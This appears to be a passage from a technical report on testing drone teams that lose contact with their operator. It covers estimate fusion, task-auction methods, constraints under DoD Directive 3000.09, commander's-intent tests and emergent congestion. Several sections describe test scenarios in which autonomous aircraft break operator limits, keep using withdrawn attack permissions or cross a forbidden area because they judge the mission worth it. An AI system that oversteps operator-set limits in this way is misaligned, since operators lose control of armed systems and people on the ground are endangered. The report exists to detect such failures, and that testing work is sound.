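1/P = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P = 2

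The typical error appears to have dropped from 2 meters to 1.4, though no aircraft has looked at the truck again. A second exchange brings the variance to 1, and after five exchanges it is 0.125. An aircraft then makes a new sighting, also with a variance of 4, that places the truck 6 meters farther along the road. With the correct variance of 4 for its existing estimate, the team would move that estimate by 3 meters. The false variance of 0.125 gives the new sighting so little weight that the estimate moves by only 18 centimeters.

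An identification number on every report would let an aircraft discard exact copies. But once an aircraft has combined ten reports into one estimate, a receiver can't remove one of them. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists other reasons two drones' estimates may share errors: common starting information, overlapping observations, the same model of the target's motion, and reports relayed by a third drone.

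Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997 according to *Decentralized State Estimation* (2023), combines estimates without assuming that they are independent. It gives them weights ω and 1 − ω, which add up to one:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

When covariance intersection combines two estimates that each have a variance of 4, the result also has a variance of 4, however the estimates are weighted. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) explain in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* that the method never understates uncertainty, however the errors are related, provided the original estimates don't understate it. Spoofing can break that condition, because the method treats a false position with a variance of 4 as a genuine measurement.

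The drawback is that real gains disappear along with the false ones. The last row of the table gives separate variances for the east–west and north–south directions.

| Estimates to combine | Variance if treated as independent | Variance with covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|
| One report twice, variance 4 | 2 (overconfident) | 4 (correct) |
| Two independent sightings, 4 each | 2 (correct) | 4 (too cautious) |
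| Two independent sightings, 1 and 4 | 0.8 (correct) | 1 (ignores the second) |
| Two independent sightings, (1, 16) and (16, 1) | (0.94, 0.94) (correct) | (1.88, 1.88) (too cautious) |

The method works best in the last case, where each group is accurate in the direction where the other is inaccurate, as with the two aircraft in the CODE example, whose lines of sight are at right angles.

*Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter* (2026) notes that merging maps with a single weight for the whole map also weakens information about cells that only the sender has observed. For example, if the sender's variance for such a cell is 1, the receiver's is 100 and the weight is one half, the merged variance is 1.98, almost twice the sender's.

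Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter bound than covariance intersection when fusing two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. A better method may exist for three or more estimates. Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck discuss a less cautious alternative in *Inverse Covariance Intersection*. For a tester, the choice of formula matters less than whether the team's reported uncertainty matches its actual errors.

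### Tasks that keep changing hands

Merging can also change which aircraft does which task. Suppose aircraft A is flying to task X, which adds 10 seconds to its route. It meets aircraft B, which already plans to visit a task next to X and would need only 8 extra seconds, so B takes X and A turns away. B then loses the neighboring task to a third aircraft, and X now adds 15 seconds to its route. X would add only 12 seconds to A's route, so A takes it back and turns around. Both transfers follow the rules, but the flying between them achieves nothing.

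*CC-OPI* is meant to prevent this in teams that may stay partitioned for most of a mission. When two drones come into range, they first merge their lists of completed tasks and delete those tasks from their plans, then negotiate over the rest. Each drone has a version number that rises whenever its list changes, and a change triggers a new broadcast. The drones merge their lists without comparing these numbers. If two drones had each completed three different tasks, both could be at version 3, and a rule that looked only for a higher number would exchange nothing.

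A completed task never leaves the list. *ConflictSync* (2025) calls this structure a grow-only set. It merges reliably in any order, but a false completion, like the wrongly reported cell in the earlier spoofing example, is permanent.

A drone locks a task by making an unbeatable claim once it is within 50 meters of the task or has started work. At the simulated speeds of 30 and 50 meters per second, a drone covers 50 meters in less than two seconds, so the lock mostly protects the five or six minutes of work after arrival. Two drones can still lock the same task if both are close, in which case the one that arrives later finds the other at work and leaves.

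The simulated drones delivered medicine and food across a field ten kilometers square. With a radio range of 250 meters, a team of ten made about 15 contacts per mission, and the median contact lasted 12 seconds. At that range, CC-OPI still completed about 80% of reachable tasks as teams grew from six drones to 16, a higher rate than any other method tested.

| Method at 250 m range | Tasks completed, 10 drones and 30 tasks | CC-OPI's lead over all team sizes (percentage points) |
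|---|---|---|
| CBBA, planned once at the start | 59% | 19.2 |
| Performance Impact, planned once at the start | 60% | 19.0 |
| CBBA, replanning in flight | 71% | 9.0 |
| Fixed territories, no bidding | 72% | 6.8 |
| Performance Impact, replanning in flight | 73% | 6.9 |
| CC-OPI | 79% | – |

CC-OPI's 19-point leads come mostly from replanning. The drones were usually out of one another's range at takeoff, so under the methods that planned only once, each drone planned alone and never corrected its plan. Letting Performance Impact replan in flight recovered 12 of the 19 points. CC-OPI's own rules account for the other seven, and that seven-point lead held up on 30 sets of scenarios not used in development.

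The lock in CC-OPI seems to reduce radio traffic more than it prevents ownership transfers. In-flight CBBA had a median of 660 transfers per mission, against 19 for CC-OPI, but the evidence on swapping is less clear than those figures suggest. CBBA's count includes every later task in a bundle that it releases, and Performance Impact without any lock also averaged about 19 transfers. Removing the lock from CC-OPI barely changed the number. Adding the lock to a version without it raised completion by 1.2 points and cut messages per completed task from about 101 to 52.

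CC-OPI's tolerance of message loss also needs cautious interpretation. Losing half of all messages changed the completion rate by only half a percentage point, a difference small enough to be chance. Delaying messages by up to ten seconds, so that some arrived out of order, also had no measurable harmful effect. But completion also stayed at about 79% when the radio range was cut from 250 meters to 75, and drones that kept to fixed territories without bidding completed 72%. Merging therefore had limited influence on the score, and a faulty merge might not have lowered it much. In the simulation, all drones also shared the same clock and none failed, which excluded two of the main causes of wrong entries.

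### The split-and-reconnect test

A direct test gives the two groups different facts on purpose and follows each fact through the merge:

1. With all links working, check that every aircraft's world model matches the others.
2. Block all messages between the two groups, but leave the links within each group open.
3. Plant the facts, using real objects or the simulated ones described earlier.
4. Reopen the links at a set time. Save every world model once a second from just before contact, along with each claim, turn and simulated attack.
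5. Compare every saved model with the ground-truth log, not only with the other models.

| Planted fact | Correct record after merging | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups see the same truck from different sides | One truck | Duplicate entry |
| Each group sees a different truck in nearly the same place | Two trucks | Wrongly joined entries |
| One group sees a roadblock; testers remove it, and the other group sees a clear road | Clear road | Older entry wins |
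| One group receives a confident false sighting | No target, or an entry marked as disputed | False entry spreads |
| Both groups keep one old report of a parked truck, variance 4 | Variance of at least 4 | Double counting |
| One aircraft lands, and another falls silent but keeps working | One lost, one working | Wrong status |

Testers should run a second version of the roadblock scenario with one aircraft's clock set wrong by more than the time between the two sightings. Both groups should have the same orders from the operator in these runs, because conflicting orders would also raise the question of authority.

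Testers measure the merge in four ways. Disagreement at contact is the share of entries in the world models that differ between any two aircraft. Time to agreement runs from the first message between the separated groups until all the models match and stay matched for, say, ten seconds. Testers also count the entries where the team agreed on a wrong value, and the actions that aircraft took before agreement because of an entry that later changed.

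Suppose six aircraft in two groups each keep a world model with 40 entries, and 14 of those entries (35%) differ between the groups when they reconnect. After 25 seconds all six models match, so the run would pass a test that measured only agreement, but three entries are wrong. For two of them, one group had the right entry before contact, and the merge replaced it with the other group's false one. Neither group ever had the third right, which suggests a sensor problem. During the 25 seconds, two aircraft also turned to avoid a roadblock that was no longer there.

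Testers should check separately for double counting of the same sighting, because it may leave the position looking right but the reported uncertainty too small. In each run, they can divide the squared position error by the team's reported variance. Over many runs, this ratio should average about 1 if the reported variance is accurate and less if it is too large. If the team reports a variance of 2 when the true variance is 4, the ratio will average 2. With 30 independent runs and normally distributed errors, an accurate variance would give an average above 1.46 only about 5% of the time. Testers should also split and rejoin the team five times without letting any aircraft see the truck again, and the reported variance should not shrink. They can also have three groups meet in turn to see whether a group counts its own report as new when another group relays it back.

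The length of a separation affects each kind of entry differently. Missing completion reports accumulate only until the groups run out of work, while moving targets become harder to locate for as long as the split lasts. The recorded status of teammates changes abruptly when a waiting limit expires, so tests should include the two separation lengths recommended earlier, one shorter and one longer than that limit.

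Abdelnaby and colleagues varied the time between contacts from zero to 500 steps and also ran searches with no contact at all. For each interval, they counted the configurations in which a merging method found the target in the fewest steps:

| Steps between contacts | Plain average fastest | Visit weighting fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 39 |
| 25 | 23 | 37 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 200 | 36 | 29 |
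| 500 | 36 | 39 |

The researchers conclude that visit weighting copes well with long blackouts, but in these counts it has a clear advantage only in short ones. Their detailed tests of sensor noise went no further than 25 steps. A drone trial with only brief separations could favor a merging rule in the same way.

A contact may also end before the merge is complete. A probability map of 10,000 cells, at four bytes per cell, takes 32 seconds to send at 10 kilobits per second, but the median contact in the CC-OPI simulations lasted 12 seconds. Testers should cut some contacts off partway through the exchange and check that no aircraft has replaced its own map with an incomplete copy of another's.

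## Testing obedience to constraints and commander's intent out of contact

Six aircraft can agree on an accurate picture of their surroundings and still do something their operator would have stopped. Once the operator link fails, only what the operator loaded beforehand can prevent that. This includes delegated constraints, such as a forbidden area, a time limit or a list of permitted targets. It may also include some version of the commander's intent, which is the mission's purpose and acceptable outcome, stated so that subordinates can act on it when the plan no longer fits.

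Testers can check a constraint, such as a ban on flying over a village, against the flight record, and any two of them should get the same answer. Intent is harder to score. For example, an order to "make sure the convoy doesn't surprise the town" leaves open how many aircraft to send, where to send them and what other work to drop, so somebody has to judge whether the drones chose sensibly.

### What "retained mission plan intent" could mean

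After the 2018 flights at Yuma, DARPA wrote that CODE's aircraft "retained mission plan intent" when communications failed, but it published no measure of this. The phrase could mean several things, and a tester would look for different evidence for each.

| Possible meaning | Observation that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The plan stayed in memory | Each aircraft's stored plan still matches the one it held before the cut |
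| The aircraft kept pursuing their objectives | They finish their tasks and take over those of lost teammates |
| The aircraft served the purpose of the plan | They depart from the plan when following it would defeat the purpose, and otherwise keep to it |

The Yuma aircraft attacked targets that appeared during the run, so they weren't only following a stored plan. But a rule such as "attack any air-defense radar in the search area" would produce the same behavior without referring to a purpose. The best evidence about whether the aircraft can follow a commander's intent would be their response to an event that made pursuing the objectives a mistake, and DARPA's account doesn't describe one.

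A pair of runs could test whether a drone team acts on the commander's intent. In both, the team watches a bridge and has the same routes, tasks and limits. The stated purpose is to warn a town about a convoy in the first run and to count traffic on the bridge in the second. In each run, after the link fails, the convoy turns off toward a ford two kilometers upstream. At least one aircraft should follow it in the first run, and all of them should stay at the bridge in the second. If the team does the same thing both times, the stated purpose had no effect on it. Some software cannot take in a purpose, so for a team that runs it, "intent" can only mean the objectives and priorities the operator entered.

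### Directive 3000.09 as a source of tests

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets US policy on weapons that can choose or attack targets with some independence. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The update is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The deadline passed in September at the latest, so a test team should check whether a newer version has replaced the 2023 text.

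The 2023 directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to a search team that carries only cameras. For armed systems, it requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that they complete attacks within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A system that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the geographic limit is new and concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography.

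When the operator link is down, a team can't get additional input, so it has to break off an attack if it reaches its time or area limit partway through. The directive doesn't cover a lost link at that point, but its wording allows no other option.

The 2023 text mentions degraded communications only as one possible cause of failure, along with others such as jamming and spoofing. In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense explicitly required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, after losing communications, not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected.

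That sentence is gone, but the newer definitions probably preserve much of its effect. Under them, a semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A team that chose its own targets whenever its link failed would have an autonomous mode. Except for certain defensive and non-lethal uses, senior officials must approve a weapon with such a mode before formal development and again before fielding.

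The wording of a target list can determine which category a team belongs to. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who lists four trucks by position before takeoff has selected the targets, while one who lists only "trucks of this type" has left the selection to the aircraft. A fielded team that attacked pop-up targets as CODE's aircraft did in simulation would probably count as autonomous, unless an operator had chosen those targets. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as still in dispute, which is a good reason for a program to settle its classification before the trial.

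Several of the directive's requirements translate into tests for a team out of contact:

| Requirement in the 2023 directive | Test with the operator link down |
|---|---|
| Complete attacks within the intended time and area | A target drives out of the permitted area while an aircraft is attacking it |
| Function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries | A red team tries to lure aircraft across a limit |
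| Avoid unintended engagements | An unlisted vehicle parks beside a listed one |
| Let operators deactivate functions | The operator sends the order just before, during and just after the cut |

The directive's definition of an unintended engagement includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive gives no method for measuring this. It also does not define "sufficient confidence" numerically, which Scharre calls a softer requirement than "ensure" in the 2012 version. A program has to choose its own figure, and the bounds for zero violations given earlier then determine the number of test runs.

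Testers also need to score excessive caution by counting the attacks a drone team breaks off needlessly, alongside its violations. The directive says that minimizing failures does not mean never engaging targets. A team that abandoned every attack as soon as it lost its link would break no limits but would be useless.

A Senate defense bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks but doesn't define that judgment, so testers would still have to.

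### Writing a limit as a formula

"Stay away from the village" is too vague to score automatically. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for stating exactly what must be true of measurements that change over time. If d is an aircraft's distance in meters from the edge of a forbidden area, a 500-meter buffer becomes

G (d > 500)

where G means "at every moment of the flight". F means "at some moment", and a subscript can set a deadline, so F₅ means "at some moment in the next five seconds".

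A formula also yields a margin, which engineers call its robustness. The margin is positive if the flight satisfied the formula and negative if the flight broke it. A few rules are enough to calculate it:

- for d > 500, the margin at each moment is d − 500;
- for G, it is the smallest margin over the period;
- for F, it is the largest;
- for "and", it is the smaller of the two margins, and for "or", the larger.

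| | Recorded distances from the edge | Closest | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 2 | 900, 740, 620, 810 m | 620 m | +120 m | Pass |
| Aircraft 5 | 880, 610, 430, 700 m | 430 m | −70 m | Fail |

The team's margin is the smaller of the two, −70 meters, because the limit applies to every aircraft. If the operator had also allowed aircraft to come closer when flying above 1,000 meters, the formula would be G (d > 500 or h > 1000), where h is the altitude. An aircraft 430 meters away at 1,150 meters altitude would have margins of −70 and +150 at that moment, so it would pass by 150 meters.

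The size of the margin is useful because near misses give a warning before a violation occurs. Twenty flights with margins of at least 100 meters are more reassuring than twenty with margins of 2 to 10 meters, although neither set has a violation. Testers can also search in simulation for the outage that makes the margin smallest, then reproduce it in a flight test.

Measurement errors make the margin imprecise. If an aircraft flies at 25 meters per second and records its position once a second, its true margin between records could be up to 12.5 meters smaller than the records show. If the recorded distance could also be wrong by up to 30 meters, a recorded margin above 42.5 meters is a certain pass, one below −30 meters is a certain failure, and anything in between is inconclusive.

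The distances must come from the ground-truth log. If jammed GPS had shifted aircraft 5's estimate of its position by 190 meters, the aircraft's own record might show a closest approach of 620 meters, which would pass comfortably. Comparing the margins from the two records helps to locate the fault. Here the software obeyed the limit based on its estimated position, and the navigation error caused the violation. Software that widened its buffer as the position estimate grew less certain might have avoided it.

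A margin doesn't show how long a violation lasted. An aircraft has a margin of −70 meters whether it stayed that far inside the buffer for three seconds or three minutes, so the report should also include the time spent inside the buffer. Margins in different units need scaling before they go into one formula, because taking the smaller of 120 meters and 40 seconds is meaningless.

Rules about attacks take the form "if this, then that":

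G (attacking → target on the list and inside the permitted area)

The directive's rule on breaking off can take the same form:

G (attack can't finish within its limits → F₅ (attack ended or operator input received))

To test the rule, a simulated truck could drive toward the edge of the permitted area and be 12 seconds from it when an aircraft's weapon is still 20 seconds from the truck. The truck would leave the area before the weapon arrived, so the aircraft has to end the attack within five seconds. If it waits for input, which can't arrive with the link down, it fails the test. The five-second limit is an assumption, since the directive sets no deadline, and each program would have to justify its own.

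A flight with no attacks satisfies both rules automatically, so it is as weak a test as a search whose shortest route never crossed the village.

### Limits that fail at the level of the team

Every aircraft can keep to its own limit while the team breaks a shared one. Take an order that allows the team four simulated missiles in all, and no aircraft more than two. After a partition, each group of three counts only the missiles it has fired itself. Both groups can fire four, for a total of eight. No aircraft has exceeded two, and both groups' records show the shared limit intact. The violation appears only in a formula that adds up the launches from every aircraft in the ground-truth log:

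G (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ + n₅ + n₆ ≤ 4)

Its margin is 4 − 8 = −4 missiles.

A safe remedy is to assign each of the four permissions to a particular aircraft before takeoff, since nobody can predict how the team will split. The team then can't fire more than four missiles, but it may be unable to use all four permissions. If three of the four permitted aircraft end up in a group that meets no targets, the other group can fire only one missile. Testers should try uneven splits like this one and report unused permissions as well as excess launches.

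A constraint can also be lost when one aircraft transfers a task to another. Aircraft 2 might have orders to inspect a truck from above 300 meters so that people on the ground don't notice the aircraft. When its battery runs low, aircraft 5 takes over, but the transfer message contains only the truck's location and the new aircraft's name. Aircraft 5 then inspects the truck from 180 meters. A test that checks aircraft 5 only against its own stored limits would miss that it flew 120 meters below the task's minimum altitude.

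The auction methods described earlier make this fault realistic. In CBBA, aircraft exchange bids and bidders' names, so the altitude limit would have to reach the new owner some other way. To test for the fault, testers can attach a limit to a task while all links work, cut the operator link, and then ground the aircraft that holds the task. They should ground its replacement too, because software may copy a limit correctly from the original order but not from a teammate. By checking each new owner's memory for the limit before the aircraft reaches the truck, testers can tell whether the transfer failed or the aircraft had the limit and ignored it.

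### Permissions that end during an outage

Some permissions expire at a set time. If permission to attack ends at minute 25 and a weapon takes one minute to reach its target, a launch at 24:30 leads to an impact at 25:30. The directive refers to completing engagements within a time frame, so the safer reading is that the weapon must hit by the deadline, which makes 24:00 the last permitted launch time. An aircraft whose clock is 40 seconds slow could still launch at 24:40. Testers should therefore run this scenario with a clock deliberately set wrong.

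A permission that the operator withdraws after the team loses contact is harder to handle because the team can't receive the withdrawal, as with the order to close a cell in the ridge search. Testers need to score separately whether the team obeyed the orders it had and how long it kept using the withdrawn permission.

The design can limit that time by making permissions expire some minutes after their last renewal. The operator's station renews them automatically while the link works. The table applies this to the 22-minute operator outage in the ridge search, assuming that the station renewed the permission just before the outage began and the operator withdrew it just after.

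| Permission lasts after last renewal | Longest use after withdrawal | Time without permission during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 22 minutes | None |

If permission to attack expires quickly, an enemy could easily disarm the team with five minutes of jamming, but if it lasts a long time, the team could act on an outdated order. The commander decides how long permissions last, and the tester checks that they lapse when they should and that the aircraft do something sensible when one lapses halfway through an attack.

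Sometimes only part of the team receives an order withdrawing permission to attack. If the western group receives it just before losing contact with the eastern group, the two will have contradictory orders when they reconnect. The withdrawal should take precedence, and no aircraft should attack after receiving it. But a merging rule that never deletes entries, like the grow-only lists described earlier, could restore the old permission. A rule that always gives withdrawals precedence avoids this and doesn't depend on the clocks, though a forged withdrawal would then stop the whole team. Testers should send both a genuine and a forged withdrawal, then have the operator grant a new permission to check that the old withdrawal doesn't block it.

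### When the plan no longer serves its purpose

Tests of intent require situations in which following the orders literally would be a mistake. In each scenario, the operator states a purpose and a plan before takeoff, the testers cut the link, and conditions then change so that the plan no longer serves the purpose.

| Purpose and plan | Change after the cut | Literal plan | What the purpose suggests |
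|---|---|---|---|
| Find a lost patrol by searching 24 cells | An aircraft finds the patrol in the third cell | Search the other 21 | Keep the patrol in view and take the news back |
| Protect a helicopter landing by attacking a radar at minute 30 | The helicopter turns back at minute 20, in view of the team | Attack the radar | Hold the attack |
| Map a flooded road for an ambulance | The ambulance takes another road | Finish the map | Map the new road |
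| Warn a town of a convoy by watching a bridge | A single car leaves the road before the bridge | Watch the bridge | Watch the bridge |

The last scenario is a control. Without cases in which the plan is still right, a team could score well by abandoning its plan whenever anything unusual happened. The aircraft must also be able to detect the change. If the helicopter turned back out of their view, attacking the radar would be a reasonable decision based on out-of-date information.

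Commanders who took no part in developing the software can then rate the runs. Each commander reads the original order and watches a replay that shows only what the aircraft had detected at each moment. The replay stops before the outcome, since a lucky result could make a poor decision look wise. The commanders rate each run as acceptable or unacceptable without seeing each other's ratings. Some replays should come from aircraft on fixed routes and some from human crews, and the commanders shouldn't know which are which.

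The report has to state how far the commanders agreed. Suppose two of them rate 40 runs. Both call 26 acceptable, both call 6 unacceptable, and they disagree on 8, with each being the stricter one four times. They agree on 80% of the runs, which sounds high. But each called 30 of the 40 acceptable, so two people handing out ratings at random in those proportions would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

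κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

The commanders' agreement was less than halfway between chance and perfect. If they disagree just as much about the human crews, the orders were probably ambiguous, and the testers should rewrite them before blaming the software. Adding commanders makes each run's rating steadier but doesn't increase the sample size, which is the number of runs.

### Whether such ratings are worth having

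The best argument for using commanders as raters is that intent is meant to cover situations nobody foresaw, which a formula written in advance cannot do. The directive also uses commander's intent to define which engagements are unintended, so a person has to decide whether an attack was consistent with that intent. Armies already rely on experienced officers to judge whether a subordinate acted sensibly out of contact. Having commanders rate independently, and reporting how closely they agree, at least lets others inspect that judgment.

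Independent ratings still have weaknesses. Commanders with the same training may agree because they share a mistaken view. They may also prefer maneuvers that look like a human pilot's to better ones that look strange. Developers who learn a panel's preferences can tune the software to please it, so each round needs new scenarios and preferably new commanders. A good rating also doesn't show why the team acted well, since a simple rule may have happened to fit the scenario. Changing the stated purpose but not the plan, as with the bridge, is a better way to find out.

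A more basic objection is that software may not need to understand intent. An article in War on the Rocks argues that humans exercise judgment when they authorize force, before a weapon is deployed, and that the phrase human "in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight. On this view, the commander must be able to predict what the drone team will do after the link fails, and is responsible for deciding whether to launch it.

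Testers can directly measure how well a commander predicts the team's behavior. Before each run, the commander reads the scenario and picks the team's most likely action from a short list. A commander who is right in 17 of 20 scenarios has a much better basis for authorizing a mission than one who is right in 9, even if the second commander's team earned higher ratings. Predictions are also easier to score than ratings, because testers can check them against the flight record. But they can't replace ratings entirely, because a team that always follows its plan literally is perfectly predictable and would still attack the radar after the helicopter had turned back.

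Neither score should offset a broken constraint. Every commander might give top marks for intent to an aircraft that crosses the forbidden village to reach an injured patrol two minutes sooner. But the aircraft still broke a limit that the operator couldn't enforce at the time, and the operator may have set that limit for a reason the aircraft couldn't detect, such as friendly troops hiding in the village.

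## Finding and explaining unexpected group behavior

A rule such as "stay 500 meters from the village" catches only problems that someone anticipated. In the ridge search, two aircraft repeatedly claimed and gave up the same truck for four minutes without breaking any rule. Testers also need ways to notice group behavior that no rule covers and to trace its cause.

### Defining a surprise before the flight

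If emergent behavior means any group pattern that nobody programmed into a single vehicle, almost everything a team does together qualifies, so testers need a narrower definition. They can require a measurement of the whole group, an expected range for that measurement, and logs showing that each vehicle followed its own rules. Instead of writing that "the aircraft behaved strangely," which can't be tested, a tester could report that responsibility for a truck switched between two aircraft 30 times in four minutes, that no simulated flight had more than five switches, and that both aircraft obeyed the bidding rules.

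Many emergent patterns are harmless or even the purpose of the software, so testers should sort them:

| Pattern | Example | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Aircraft spread out over a search area without assigned zones | Score how well it works |
| Known side effect | Drones get in one another's way at takeoff | Set a limit and check it |
| Surprise | Two aircraft keep trading one task | Find the cause |

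The developers should list the intended patterns and known side effects before the trial. Otherwise, they could later claim that any odd behavior was an expected side effect. Unexpected behavior needs explaining even when it helps. If two aircraft happen to loiter over a ridge and relay the team's messages, the team may come to depend on them, and a software update that stops the loitering would split the team into two groups that can't communicate with each other.

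A fault in one vehicle can look like group behavior. If one aircraft keeps drifting away from the others, testers can give its role to a spare and repeat the run. If the spare flies normally, the original aircraft probably has a bad sensor or radio. If the spare also drifts away, the cause is more likely in the shared software or in how the aircraft affect one another. Testers can tell these two causes apart by checking each logged decision against the specification, because a programming error makes at least one aircraft deviate from it.

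### A traffic jam in 800 simulated trials

The best-documented group pattern from DARPA's OFFSET program is congestion. Traffic jams formed over the launch area as blocked drones in Raytheon BBN's swarm hovered, though none of the drones had instructions to form one. The developers expected some congestion, but its size and causes surprised them.

Before the final exercise, Brown and Adams ran 800 simulated trials of the Fort Campbell site. In each, 60 drones had to inspect 12 buildings, with four drones photographing the sides of each building and a fifth the roof. The researchers varied three things:

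- the distance between parked drones (2, 3, 4 or 5 meters);
- the number of launch waves (1, 2, 3, 4 or 6), which were 90 seconds apart;
- the parking pattern (square or hexagonal).

These make 40 combinations, each with 20 trials. Each trial continued for 20 minutes after the last wave. The simulator recorded a block whenever a drone couldn't find a clear path, and merged blocks less than ten seconds apart into one.

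Parking the drones 2 meters apart produced the fewest blocks. It also produced significantly more total time blocked than parking them 4 or 5 meters apart. Tightly packed drones got stuck over the launch area for so long that they never reached the places where they might have met new blockages. An invented example with ten drones shows how far apart the two measures can be:

| | Blocks per drone | Length of each | Total blocks | Total time blocked |
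|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight parking | 1 | 12 minutes | 10 | 120 drone-minutes |
| Loose parking | 4 | 15 seconds | 40 | 10 drone-minutes |

Tight parking causes a quarter as many blocks but 12 times the total blocked time, which is what drains the batteries. Brown and Adams conclude that total duration is the more meaningful measure and recommend reporting the count with it.

Widening the spacing to as much as 4 meters reduced congestion, but a fifth meter reduced it little further. Three waves led to significantly less blocked time than one wave or six. The researchers had expected a hexagonal pattern to save space without adding congestion, but it significantly increased both the number of blocks and the time blocked.

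Another 800 trials, for a different mock town, show how sensitive the jam was to the mission plan. They used two sets of 12 buildings with similar layouts. For one set, blocked time was lowest with two waves and rose with more. For the other, it fell as the number of waves increased to three, then leveled off. Brown and Adams suspect that small differences between the sets caused this, such as two buildings on opposite sides of the street at one end of the launch area. A crew can't assume that the best number of waves for one plan will suit the next.

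### The shift of November 16, 2021

Brown and Adams compared their simulations with a real shift on which BBN staged 91 vehicles and deployed 74. They analyzed the drones' first hour, then simulated that hour 20 times using the saved mission plan and the drones' actual parking positions.

| Drone blocks | Real shift | Simulated average (standard deviation) | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
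| New blocks at the start | 31 | 38 (9.4) | 0.7 below |
| Blocks under 30 seconds | 195 | 203 (23.6) | 0.3 below |
| Blocks from 30 seconds to a minute | 46 | 17 (3.2) | 9 above |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.82 between the real and simulated numbers of blocks over time and 0.996 for how long blocks lasted. It concludes that crews can use the simulator to plan launches. The second correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to compare the number of blocks in 21 bands of duration, one of which holds most of the blocks in both the real and simulated data. If the two bands in the table were the only ones with any blocks, the correlation would still be about 0.99, even though the real swarm had nearly three times as many blocks lasting 30 seconds to a minute as the simulated one.

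The blocks also occurred in different places. In the simulation, drones repeatedly blocked one another around a building at the edge of town, where the real drones had no blocks. The organizers had heavily fortified that building with simulated hazards, which disabled real drones as they approached and sent them home. The simulator had no hazards, so its drones stayed and got in one another's way. A tester who saw only a map of the blocks might conclude that the real drones had managed the traffic better.

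Only one new block began between minutes 10 and 15 of the real shift. By then most drones had flown home because they were disabled, had finished their work or were low on battery. Dividing blocked time by the drones' total flight time would keep an idle swarm from appearing efficient.

The simulation also left out the commander's manual orders, which included nudging stuck drones to a new altitude and stopping their tasks. Real and simulated flights therefore differed in at least two ways besides the drones, and the published comparison can't show which difference produced the extra medium-length blocks. Repeating the simulation with the hazards added, then with the manual orders added, would help separate their effects. Brown and Adams write that a simulator able to disable drones was beyond the program's scope.

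### From an unusual measurement to its cause

Before a flight, testers choose measures of group behavior, such as task transfers per minute, time drones spend blocked, number of separate groups and distance between neighbors. They simulate the planned mission several hundred times and record the range of each measure. DoD suggests using standard deviations or percentiles to find outliers. Percentiles are safer for measures like task transfers, which may be zero in most flights and 20 in a few. The simulations also need the same link conditions as the real flight, or the effects of planned outages will look unexpected.

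**Raising alarms.** During or after the flight, testers flag each measure that falls outside its simulated range. An alarm shows only that the flight differed from the simulation. On November 16, a range of three standard deviations would have flagged the blocks of 30 seconds to a minute, but factors missing from the simulator could explain them. Flying a few ordinary missions first would show which measures the simulator routinely gets wrong.

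**Replaying the logs.** Testers then feed each aircraft's recorded messages and sensor readings into a copy of its software on the ground. If the copy makes the same decisions, they can trace how it reached them step by step. DoD recommends building recording tools into the software so that testers can tell coding errors from poor algorithms, insufficient training data and sensor problems, though it warns that the volume of data can be overwhelming. Testers can use a replay to explain what each aircraft did, but not to find out what would have happened if one had acted differently. For example, if aircraft 3 had made a different bid, aircraft 4 would have received a different message, which isn't in the recording.

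**Removing one cause at a time.** To answer that question, testers rebuild the flight in a simulation where the aircraft can respond to one another, then change one thing per set of runs. Suppose five of six aircraft crowded into the same cell after a partition, and the simulation reproduces this:

| Change to the simulation | Runs with crowding, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| All links restored | 0 |
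| Rule for taking over a silent group's cells switched off | 1 |
| Slow clock corrected | 9 |

The crowding seems to require both the lost links and the takeover rule, while the clock has little effect. Correcting one problem at a time can miss some causes. If a run has both a slow clock and a lost message, and either is enough to cause crowding, the drones will still crowd after testers correct just one, so neither problem appears to matter. Testers can look for such cases by starting from a run with no problems and adding one at a time.

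### False alarms

Watching more measures makes false alarms more likely, just as making more statistical comparisons does. If each of 20 independent measures has a normal range that contains 95% of ordinary flights, an ordinary flight has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm. In practice, the measures are correlated. When a team spreads out, for instance, the spacing between drones increases and their links weaken. Correlation lowers the chance that an ordinary flight sets off any alarm, but it also means one harmless event can set off several.

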